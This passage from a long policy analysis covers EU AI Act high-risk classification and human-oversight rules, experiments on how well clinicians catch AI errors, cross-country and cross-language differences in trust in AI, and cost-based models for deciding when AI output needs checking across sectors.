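| Is it a regulated product that needs outside assessment? | No | Yes, a medical device | No |
| Is its use on the list? | Yes, judging creditworthiness | Not needed | Yes, helping to examine visa applications |
| Does the exemption apply? | No, because it profiles people | No, because it covers only listed uses | Yes, if it only files documents by type |
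| Result | High-risk | High-risk | Not high-risk, but the provider must register it |

The credit scorer is on the list because a score can determine whether someone gets a loan, a home or electricity. Its provider cannot use the exemption because the scorer profiles people, which means it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them, in this case their finances.

Small changes in purpose can change whether a credit scorer is high-risk. A scorer that assesses only companies is not high-risk. Neither is one used only for holiday loans, which the Commission does not consider an essential service. A scorer used for both holiday loans and mortgages is high-risk. AI whose main purpose is to detect fraud in loan applications falls outside this entry, although an honest applicant who is wrongly flagged could be refused a mortgage.

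South Korea classifies the scorer in much the same way but adds a test. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, names loan screening among the areas where AI can be "high-impact", but the system must also be capable of significantly affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights. A company that is unsure whether its system qualifies can ask the science ministry. In the EU, a listed system that profiles people is high-risk without any further test.

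The diagnostic AI, for example IDx-DR, is itself a medical device. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment nearly always needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to check products. The diagnostic AI therefore meets both conditions for a regulated product, whether or not a doctor reviews the images. The cancer-drug program that the FDA exempts would probably also be high-risk in the EU.

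The document sorter qualifies for the exemption if it only scans files, puts them in fixed folders such as "identity documents" and marks exact duplicates. It does not qualify if it hides documents or labels some of them "less useful", because that involves evaluating the evidence. It also does not qualify if it is part of a larger system whose combined output influences the decision.

The exemption is based on the assumption that sorting errors do little harm. If the tool misfiled one document in 200 and each application contained 20, almost one application in ten would have a document in the wrong folder. An officer who reads the whole file would lose a few minutes, but one who opens only the "supporting evidence" folder might refuse an applicant because a bank statement was in another folder. The Commission says that once a system meets one of the four conditions, there is no separate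 assessment of how much risk it poses.

General-purpose models are harder to classify. On the Commission's reading, a model marketed for almost any task is a high-risk system unless its provider clearly and consistently rules out high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. If the provider does rule them out but a bank adapts the model to score borrowers anyway, the bank takes on the provider's duties. In the United States, by contrast, offering a chatbot for almost everything has helped to keep it outside the FDA's oversight.

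### What Articles 14 and 15 require

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret or reject the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

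Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The Act prescribes a particular check only when AI identifies someone remotely, for example from their face. At least two people must then normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. In all other cases, the provider and the user choose the check, and neither has to measure how many errors it catches.

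Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's life. It gives no number, but providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions. No single number would work for all high-risk systems. Missing one case in eight, as IDx-DR did, may be tolerable for a disease that progresses slowly. A camera system that stops an industrial robot when someone walks into its path is also high-risk in the EU, and missing one person in eight would be disastrous. But the Act also gives no method for choosing a number, such as weighing the harm from an error against the cost of preventing it.

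### The missing standards and the new dates

A joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is supposed to supply the technical detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Standards are voluntary, but most companies will probably prefer that protection to defending their own idea of "appropriate" accuracy. The committee could therefore have more influence than the legislators over how much error is acceptable.

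The first standard to complete this process is EN 18286, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), published on 2 December. The standard covers how a provider manages quality (Article 17) but does not define effective oversight or appropriate accuracy. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published standards from the committee and 35 in development. CEN's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May.

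To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final formal vote on a draft standard if the consultation on it went well. They would leave any comments for the next version, so the first edition could be in use with known faults. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman has asked the Commission to make sure the standards bodies work more openly.

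The missing standards were a major reason for delaying the high-risk rules. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, set these dates, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and *Digital Omnibus on AI* report:

| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as diagnostic devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

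Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank's supplier could therefore launch a credit scorer in November 2027 and avoid the rules as long as it didn't significantly change the design. This gives suppliers a reason to keep an old model when a better one is available.

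The regulation did not rewrite Articles 14 and 15, but they may not apply in full to every product. The official text, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, allows the Commission to limit them where a product's own safety law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply, so a maker of diagnostic AI does not yet know exactly which duties it will have in 2028.

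### Whether professionals catch AI errors

Article 14 relies on the idea that competent people who understand a system and know about automation bias will catch enough of its errors. Experiments suggest that clinicians catch some errors, but often too few to make up for an inaccurate system.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the other doctors. The 73 per cent includes the three cases with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the doctors given flawed advice scored about 62 per cent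 on the three with planted errors.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians from 21 countries on multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with the sources it cited, and could change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The published counts also show how the result depended on whether the AI was right:

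| | AI right (644 answers) | AI wrong (92 answers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician right before seeing the AI's answer | 73 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Physician right afterwards | 90 per cent | 34 per cent |

The cited sources made physicians more likely to follow both good and bad advice. When a physician had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 77 per cent of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34 per cent if not. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the AI's, but in 8 of 23 if they did. These last groups are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers appeared to have support, so the questions where the AI's answer seemed supported may have been harder. The result is still a warning for rules like the FDA's, because a clinician can review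 the basis for a recommendation and be misled by it.

The AI was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer. They ended up right in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, but wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right. The checking rule does not account for such wrong rejections of correct output, which here outweighed the benefit of the check. If those rates held for other systems, this kind of oversight would improve on the AI's accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about 24 per cent of the time.

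This does not mean hospitals should remove the doctor, because the calculation counts every mistake equally and a doctor might be best at catching the dangerous ones. Doctors also examine patients and notice things that a written question leaves out. But a 2026 randomised trial led by Everett, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that clinicians working with AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

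*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an older experiment that shows how much experience helps. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
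| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. The AI was simulated and was wrong in 30 per cent of cases, an error rate few hospitals would accept. A more accurate tool would do less damage overall, although radiologists who rarely saw a mistake might be less alert to one.

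*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a randomised trial of AI for reading lung tissue samples. Using the AI made pathologists less accurate in only 0.6 per cent of readings, and in 0.2 per cent they had adopted an AI error. These are shares of all readings, not just those in which the AI was wrong, so the second figure would be the same if the AI had been wrong in only 0.2 per cent of readings and the pathologists had followed it every time. The trial is good evidence that this AI did little harm, but the low figures could reflect its accuracy more than the pathologists' vigilance.

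### Training, interfaces and independent first judgements

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these experiments test poor oversight and that better training or design would help. Training probably helps a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 175 university students imagining that they were clinicians picked up less of the AI's bias when they were warned that it could be wrong. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had much more training than a warning, but planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented a larger drop.

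The EU has relaxed its general duty on AI training. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have had to take measures to support AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires high-risk systems to have trained overseers.

Interface design matters, but adding explanations does not reliably protect clinicians from bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Designers might therefore do better to make checking quicker, for example by showing each claim next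 to the exact passage it relies on. The clinician still has to judge whether the passage fits the patient.

Asking professionals to decide before they see the AI's answer has better support. In earlier experiments on appropriate reliance, committing to an answer first tended to help, and in Everett's trial, AI improved diagnosis whether clinicians consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. A hospital can therefore ask for an independent first judgement without losing the benefit of the AI. This safeguard is only partial, because the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues all answered first and still abandoned their answer about a third of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

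A standard for Article 14 could require providers to test human oversight. They would plant errors in realistic cases, then report how many the intended users caught and how many correct outputs they rejected. The result would apply only to similar users with similar time to check, so a hospital that gave its radiologists half as long per scan would need to repeat the test.

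## How trust in AI differs between countries and languages

A hospital that measures how many AI errors its doctors catch cannot assume that the result holds abroad. People in some countries are far more willing to trust AI than people in others, and the same phrase can have different effects in different languages. Regulators, and companies that sell one system worldwide, therefore have to decide whether the calibration target, which is how much people should rely on a particular system, should depend on how much a population already trusts AI.

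### What surveys find

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of trust in AI, covering 47 countries. The researchers, based at the University of Melbourne and partly funded by the consulting firm KPMG, questioned 48,340 people online between November 2024 and January 2025, about 1,000 in each country. They randomly assigned each person one of four subjects: AI in general, generative AI, AI that helps managers hire and promote staff, or AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients. They then asked people to rate their willingness to trust it on a seven-point scale, and counted the top three ratings as willing.

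Overall, 46 per cent were willing. The researchers found a consistent gap between the 17 countries that the International Monetary Fund classes as emerging economies and the rest:

| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Willing to trust AI | 57 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Consider AI trustworthy | 69 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Accept its use at least moderately | 84 per cent | 65 per cent |
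| Use AI at least every few months | 80 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Feel at least moderately worried about it | 56 per cent | 64 per cent |

Nigeria had the highest share of people willing to trust AI, at 79 per cent, and Finland the lowest, at 25 per cent. Medical AI was the most trusted of the four subjects in 42 of the 47 countries. But the researchers' measure of trust included willingness to share information with a system as well as willingness to rely on its output. For medical AI, 57 per cent of people were willing to share information and 48 per cent to rely on the output.

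A person's country is a weak predictor of whether they trust AI. The share of people willing to trust AI varies between countries with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, which is a variance of 0.015. Overall, 46 per cent of people are willing to trust AI, so the total variance of this yes-or-no answer is 0.46 × 0.54, or about 0.25. Differences between countries therefore account for only about 6 per cent of the variation, and the rest is between people in the same country. The split might be somewhat different on the full seven-point scale.

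National scores can also change quickly. In 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52 to 43 per cent in about two years. In Japan it fell from 43 to 21 per cent. National culture is unlikely to change that fast, so the scores probably also reflect the news and people's experience with recent products.

Newer polls measure feelings about AI more than trust in it. According to IOL's *IA vai roubar empregos?*, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries in the first half of 2026. Pew's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that 40 per cent of adults in the typical high-income country were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 31 per cent in the typical middle-income country. The shares who were more excited than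 concerned were almost the same, at 14 and 13 per cent respectively.

Five days after Pew published its survey, Gallup released results that sounded much more positive. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. Both results can be true because many people in Pew's survey said they were equally concerned and excited, and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) also found that the same people often feel both. The balance in a poll's results therefore depends heavily on how the pollster asks the question.

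### Why the scores are hard to compare

Estimates of trust in AI within a single country can differ as much as the averages for emerging and advanced economies do. Realtid's *AI skulle vinna världen, istället växer misstron* cites surveys in which 72 to 87 per cent of people in China trust AI, while Gillespie and colleagues put the share at 68 per cent. These estimates span 19 points, and the gap Gillespie and colleagues found between emerging and advanced economies is 18 points.

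One reason is response style, meaning people's habits when answering questionnaires. People in some populations tend to agree with whatever they are asked or choose the ends of a scale, while people in others prefer the middle. In the 47-country survey, 19 per cent of people chose the midpoint. If half of them had ticked "somewhat willing" instead, the share willing to trust AI would have risen from 46 to about 55 per cent without any change of opinion.

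However, a general habit of agreeing cannot explain the whole gap, because it would also have made people in emerging economies report more worry, and they reported less.

Translation causes a related problem. Gillespie and colleagues had separate translators put each questionnaire into the local language and then back into English. This catches mistranslations, but people in different countries may still use the rating scale differently. Researchers can test for that by checking whether answers to related questions follow the same pattern in each country, a property called measurement invariance. Chien (2016), in *The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation*, developed a trust questionnaire with about 1,000 participants and tested it this way in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey.

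Even when a survey question is translated well, respondents may also be judging different systems. A short description of medical AI could remind one person of a hospital scanner and another of a chatbot they use because the nearest clinic is hours away.

The samples differ too. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 87 per cent of the Indian respondents had a university degree, compared with 31 per cent of the Germans, and 92 per cent of Indian and Nigerian respondents used AI at least every few months. Pew found that in the typical middle-income country 28 per cent of adults had heard nothing about AI. Gillespie and colleagues still found the gap after adjusting for age and education, but such adjustments cannot account for the views of people who never go online.

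Finally, a trust score partly measures trust in institutions. In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model, the strongest influence on trust in AI was whether people thought the laws were adequate and had confidence in the organisations using it. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) found that about eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trust their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with about four in ten or fewer in Chile, Colombia and Peru. Someone who doubts that a hospital would notice a faulty AI has a reason to distrust the AI that is unrelated to culture.

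### Pilots and automation

Professional training does not remove national differences in attitudes. In 1997, Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt published a survey of airline pilots in 12 nations about cockpit automation. Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues write in *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management* that the national differences were unexpectedly large. Many people in aviation had assumed that culture had no effect in the cockpit, and pilots everywhere did give similar answers to some questions. For example, when pilots were asked whether they liked their job, the average in each of the 19 countries surveyed was at least 4.5 out of 5.

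In countries with high power distance, where people accept that juniors should not question their superiors, pilots liked automation more and were more likely to say they would use it in all circumstances. Swiss pilots had the lowest average on a combined score for preferring and relying on automation, and Brazilian pilots had the highest. Helmreich and colleagues suggest that some crews may treat the computer as a senior colleague whom they should not question.

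That explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers compared national averages, and countries with high power distance may also differ from others in their airlines' rules, training and aircraft. The surveys also recorded what pilots said about automation, not what they did when it was wrong.

### An experiment in three countries

Chien, Lewis and colleagues measured behaviour directly in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*. They recruited 120 students in each of the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. Each student guided five simulated drones, keeping them away from one another and from danger zones. In one version, a program offered to change a drone's route without showing why, and in another it also marked the danger on the map. The program's new routes were always safe, but one alert in ten was a false alarm.

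| Average number of new routes accepted | Reason hidden | Reason shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States and Turkey | 5.5 | 13.2 |
| Taiwan | 11.3 | 14.7 |

When students could not see the program's reason, Taiwanese students accepted about twice as many routes as students from the other countries. The difference between countries that remained when the reason was shown was small enough to be due to chance. Acceptance rates ranged from 22 per cent among Turkish students who could not see the reason to 79 per cent among Taiwanese students who could.

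The design of the program mattered more than the country. The published statistics imply that, setting aside the effects of the other factors, showing the reason accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in acceptance and country for about 3 per cent. Most of the variation was between students from the same country who used the same version. In related work, *Relation between trust attitudes towards automation, Hofstede’s cultural dimensions* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) found that individual differences significantly affected trust in automation among people from the same three countries.

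Trust questionnaires would have predicted the students' behaviour poorly. Americans began with the most trust in automation and Turks with the least, but the Taiwanese, who were in between, accepted the most routes when no reason was given. For these unexplained routes, differences in trust accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in acceptance among Turkish students and 7 per cent among Americans, but had no clear effect among the Taiwanese. Trust surveys would therefore give regulators a better estimate of how much people rely on AI in some countries than in others.

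The researchers attribute the differences to culture, but acknowledge that the groups may have differed in other ways. The American students came from information science and the others from business. The Turkish students used computers for about 18 hours a week, compared with 31 for the students in Taiwan. The analysis also appears to treat each student's two sessions as if they came from different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

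*The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which students from all three countries used a program that helped them find targets. Their initial trust differed between countries, but varying the program's reliability had broadly similar effects on trust in all three.

### The same words in different languages

The same person can rely on AI more in one language than in another. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they read only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", and decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer.

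The researchers also had three AI models answer thousands of exam questions in each language and indicate their confidence. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three, when its answers sounded certain.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How often people relied on answers that sounded certain | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| How often such answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
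| Chance that a person relies on such an answer and it is wrong | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The combined risk was more than 50 per cent higher in Japanese than in English. The model's more frequent errors in Japanese contributed more to this gap than readers' greater reliance on its confident answers. The risk in Japanese would have been 9.9 per cent if people had relied on confident answers only as often as in English, and 8.9 per cent if the model had been wrong only as often as in English.

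Rathi and colleagues also found that bilingual participants relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, because phrases like "I think" are so common in Japanese that they carry less of a warning. GPT-4o followed normal Japanese usage and hedged most of its answers in that language. A developer who tests a warning in English and then translates it could therefore end up with a weaker one.

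These figures show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size in real work. Participants judged an opening phrase without seeing the answer, and nothing important depended on their choice. The English figure also averages all three groups of bilingual speakers, so it doesn't compare Japanese speakers only with themselves. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer confident mistakes.

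### Professionals in different countries

No recent experiment seems to have given clinicians in several countries the same AI advice and compared how they used it. Chanda and colleagues tested doctors from 21 countries, but too few to compare one country with another. Qazi and colleagues tested doctors only in Pakistan.

In the chemotherapy study by Tacconelli and colleagues, being a doctor made a much larger difference than living in another country, though the two countries compared, the United States and Germany, are fairly similar. Across the four versions of the case, American and German adults' average ratings of the doctor's response to the AI differed by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, while those of German doctors and other German adults differed by about 0.9 points.

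### One diagnostic tool in two countries

There are three main views on what regulators should do about these differences:

- Culture should not affect the target, because a system is equally reliable everywhere.
- Culture should affect the target, because societies differ in how they weigh harms and how much they value human judgement.
- Culture should affect only the wording and training that people need to reach a common target.

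Differences in trust that look cultural may partly reflect scarcity. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people in emerging economies may see more benefit in AI because it fills gaps, such as a shortage of doctors. A patient who would otherwise see nobody may reasonably accept an AI that a patient with a specialist nearby would refuse. Scarcity does not explain every difference, since more than half of Norwegians were willing to trust AI but only a quarter of Finns, and both countries are rich. Gillespie and colleagues think this may be partly because Norwegians have more experience with AI and more training in it.

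Suppose two countries use the same AI to diagnose an eye disease. It is wrong in 6 per cent of cases in both, a wrong diagnosis does harm worth 2,000, and a specialist's check catches 80 per cent of errors. In the first country a check costs 40. In the second, specialists are scarce, and a check costs 150 once travel and the harm from waiting are included. Assume that going without the AI would be worse than either option in both countries. The checking rule then gives these expected costs per patient:

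| | Accept the AI's result unchecked | Accept it after a check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many specialists | 120 | **64** |
| Few specialists | **120** | 174 |

The first country should check every result and the second should not. These answers depend on how scarce specialists are in each country, not on how much people there trust AI, so the target should change when the scarcity eases. If specialists could read the images remotely for less than 96 per patient, the second country should start checking as well.

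A shortage of specialists can make errors more harmful, so it does not always justify less checking. The FDA could tolerate missed cases from IDx-DR partly because patients should be seeing an eye specialist anyway. Where few patients see one, a missed case may go untreated until the patient loses their sight. If this raised the harm from a wrong diagnosis to 3,500 in the second country, accepting results unchecked would cost 210 and checking them would cost 192, so checking would be worthwhile despite its price.

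### Should culture change the target?

The argument for one worldwide target is strongest when the same machine does the same job. The drone program was equally reliable in Pittsburgh, Taipei and Istanbul, so Turkish students had no reason to accept fewer of its routes than Taiwanese students did. European and US regulators set almost the same limits on how often an aircraft system may fail, and passengers would find it strange if the limit depended on the airline's nationality.

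But AI is often less reliable in some places and languages than in others. In Rathi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o answered 81 per cent of exam questions correctly in English and 76 per cent in Mandarin. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 59 per cent in English to 31 per cent in Japanese, a language it did not officially support. Medical AI can also do worse on patients unlike those in its training data. If the eye tool were wrong in 10 per cent of cases in the country with few specialists, checking its results there would be slightly cheaper than accepting them unchecked. These differences are a reason to measure accuracy in each place and language rather than adjust the target for culture.

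The argument for letting culture affect the target is that the loss from an error is partly a value judgement. In the country with few specialists, checking becomes worthwhile if people put the loss from a wrong diagnosis above 3,125 instead of at 2,000, and medical evidence cannot settle whether they should. Some societies may also value a human decision even when it is no more accurate. Countries already make such choices through their laws. South Korea and the EU, for example, define high-risk uses differently.

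Trust surveys are a poor basis for these choices because they measure whether people trust AI, not how bad they think a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary referral. Using a national average would also impose one view on people who disagree, and most of the disagreement is within countries. Survey results can also go out of date quickly. In Japan, a target set from the 2022 survey would have been out of date by 2024.

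Lowering the requirements where trust is high could be dangerous, because people who trust AI more may check it less carefully. High trust does not mean that people want weaker rules, either. Gillespie and colleagues found that majorities in almost every country favoured regulating AI, and that people were more willing to trust AI if someone monitored its reliability. If a country wants a different target, its legislature or regulator should say which harm it weighs differently and by how much.

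The view that culture should affect only wording and training has the best experimental support. Showing students why the program proposed changing a route removed most of the difference between countries. The results in Japanese show why developers should test warnings separately in each language. Research on crew resource management, which trains airline crews to share information and catch one another's mistakes, supports a similar conclusion. The training was less effective when airlines used American and other Western courses unchanged with crews elsewhere, so Helmreich and colleagues recommend the same safety goals everywhere, with training that suits the local culture.

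But wording and training may not be enough. If specialists in the first country deferred to the eye tool and caught only 40 per cent of its errors, checking would cost 112 per patient, only slightly less than the 120 for accepting results unchecked. Training might restore the higher rate, but until there is evidence that it does, the policy should use the rate that specialists actually achieve. Companies also shouldn't train people out of distrust that is justified, for example because the regulator rarely investigates complaints.

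Developers also need to know whether users trust automation too much or too little. Training Taiwanese users to be more sceptical, as the pilots' attitudes and the students' behaviour might suggest, could have made them perform worse in the drone experiment. About nine in ten alerts were correct, but even the Taiwanese students who could see the reason accepted only 79 per cent of the suggested routes. Some of the students who refused a route steered the drone to safety by hand. Accepting every suggestion would have prevented all the collisions between drones and caused a few needless detours, but no group came close to doing so.

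## Why one target does not fit every sector

Sectors can rarely share a target, because an error does different harm in each and people have different means of catching it. Two countries can reasonably share one, though, when the same AI does the same job in both. The table compares how each sector sets its target. It leaves out national differences in trust because they are not a way of setting a target.

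| Field | What is measured | Benchmark | Number | Who checks | Who bears the loss | How the target changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft systems | Severity of a failure, and evidence from development | Acceptable failure rate for each class | 1 in 1 billion flight hours for catastrophic failures | Manufacturer and regulator, before use | Passengers and crew | Regulators revise rules and guidance |
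| US software that advises doctors | Nothing | The doctor can review the basis of the advice | None | Doctor | Patient | The FDA revises its guidance |
| IDx-DR | Sensitivity and specificity | Majority verdict of three expert readers | Above 75 and 77.5 per cent | FDA, before sale | Patient | Each new product brings its own evidence |
| Utah prescription renewals | Agreement between doctors and the AI | The reviewing doctor's decision | 250 reviews per medication group | The company's doctors | Patient, and the company if sued | The state office amends the agreement |
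| Malpractice law | The doctor's conduct | A reasonably competent doctor | None | Court, after harm | Patient, and the doctor or hospital if found liable | Courts decide new cases |
| Court papers | Whether the contents are true | No invented cases | Zero | Lawyer, then judge | Client, lawyer and court | Courts and bar associations revise their rules |
| Banks' trading models | Days when losses exceed VaR | The model's own prediction | At most 4 in 250 days for the green zone | Bank and supervisor, continuously | Shareholders first | The Basel Committee revises the standard |
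| EU high-risk AI | Accuracy, as the provider states it | "Appropriate" for the purpose | None | Provider and trained overseers | The person affected | Standards bodies fill in the detail, and the Commission can amend the list |

These numbers do not fit on one scale because their units differ. Aircraft limits are per flight hour, IDx-DR's are per patient with or without the disease, and a bank's are per trading day. They also count different kinds of events, so zero is not always a good result. Filing no invented cases is the basic standard for a lawyer, but a bank with no exceptions for years may have a poor model.

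Two questions matter in most of the rows: how much harm an error would do, and whether anyone independently checks the output. But the FDA's exemption for advisory software ignores severity, and human oversight does not take a system out of the EU's high-risk tier. Hardly any field measures d, the share of errors its checkers catch, so the figure is usually an assumption.

The fields differ most in when they demand evidence. Aviation regulators want it before anyone relies on a system, malpractice courts look for it after someone has been hurt, and bank supervisors collect it continually. Utah's agreement starts with full review and later moves to sampling.

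Each approach needs conditions that other fields lack. Proof before use requires a fixed function and known operating conditions, and an AI that drafts legal briefs has neither. Blame afterwards works only if someone notices the error and can connect it to a person, but a missed case of eye disease may not come to light for years. Continuous testing requires many outcomes that arrive quickly, and errors minor enough to learn from. Supervisors can test trading models this way, but a regulator that did the same with autopilots would have to rely on crashes as data.

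### One model in three jobs

Suppose one AI model has a 1 per cent error rate in each of three jobs: writing an internal memo, supplying a citation for a court filing and reading a medical scan. The costs below are illustrative.

| | Internal memo | Court citation | Scan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a check (c) | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| Share of errors the check catches (d) | 80 per cent | 95 per cent | 50 per cent |
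| Loss from a wrong output (L) | 500 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| Tolerable error rate without a check, c ÷ (d × L) | 5 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 0.02 per cent |
| Expected cost unchecked | **5** | 50 | 5,000 |
| Expected cost with a check | 21 | **7.50** | **2,550** |

Only the memo should go unchecked. Requiring people to check everything would waste 16 on each memo. Skipping checks whenever AI is 99 per cent accurate would add 42.50 to the cost of each citation and 2,450 to that of each scan.

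These decisions don't depend much on the exact losses. The memo would need a check only if an error cost more than 2,500, five times the assumed figure. The citation check would remain worthwhile unless an invented case cost less than about 530, and the scan check unless a wrong reading cost less than 10,000. But text can move from one job to another, and if a lawyer pastes a paragraph from the memo into a brief, it needs the same checking as the rest of the brief.

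Checking the AI's reading of a scan can be worthwhile and still leave too much risk. After the check, one scan in 200 would still have an error, and these errors would cost an average of 2,500 per scan. If reading a scan without the AI costs an extra 100, leaving the AI out is better whenever the radiologist's own error rate is below 0.49 per cent.

### Obstacles to a common target

The calculation expresses every harm in money, which is easier for a bad memo than for a misread scan. A bad memo wastes a few hours of work, an invented citation can lose a client's case, and a misread scan can kill someone. Even within one job, harms can be hard to compare, as with a missed case of eye disease and an unnecessary referral.

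A policymaker can avoid some of this difficulty by asking only whether a harm is above or below the break-even point. Almost everyone would agree that a misread brain scan is worse than losing 10,000. The question is harder for moderate harms, such as a wrongly refused loan or a week of needless worry about cancer. A single target for every sector would require agreement on how to weigh such harms against each other.

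Errors also cluster, and an average error rate does not show this. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same AI on equal numbers of scans. It is always right at 99 of them and always wrong at the other, which has an unusual scanner. The average error rate is 1 per cent, but no hospital has that rate. If reviewers checked 250 scans drawn at random from all 100 hospitals, they would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one error. If they drew the 250 from five hospitals chosen at random, the chance would be 5 per cent.

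Clustering can make the same number of errors more harmful. A bank might absorb 100 bad loans spread over ten years but struggle if they all failed in the same month. Clustering also makes extra checks less useful. If each reader of a scan independently caught half the remaining errors, the checking rule would justify six readers, since even the sixth would prevent a loss of 78 at a cost of 50. In practice, the sixth reader would probably miss many of the same subtle abnormalities as the first five.

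Models also change faster than rules. By the formula used for Utah's renewals, n ≈ 3 × L ÷ c, an organisation would need about 75 clean reviews for memos, 3,000 for citations and 30,000 for scans before it stopped checking them. A hospital that reads 100 scans a day would need 300 days. If its supplier updated the model every three months and each update restarted the count, the hospital would never finish. Rules take even longer, as the delays to the aviation industry's standard and the EU's high-risk rules show.

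Finally, many targets compare AI with people, whose performance may change as they use it. Suppose radiologists misread 0.4 per cent of scans without AI. Working by hand then costs 2,100 per scan, including the extra cost of 100, which is less than the 2,550 for using the AI with a check. If years of relying on AI raised their unaided error rate to 0.6 per cent, working by hand would cost 3,100, and the AI would become the better choice even though it had not improved. Radiologists might instead learn from the AI and make fewer errors on their own, so the AI would have to perform better to be worth using. A hospital could track these changes by having radiologists read some scans without AI every month, although that would take up some of the time the AI saves.

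### Developers' usage policies

AI developers already have a rule that applies across sectors. In late 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". By June 2026, OpenAI had narrowed the ban to building or offering AI tools that give such advice to others, which seems to leave people free to ask about their own illness or lawsuit. Under the newer wording, users also may not suggest that the AI holds professional credentials.

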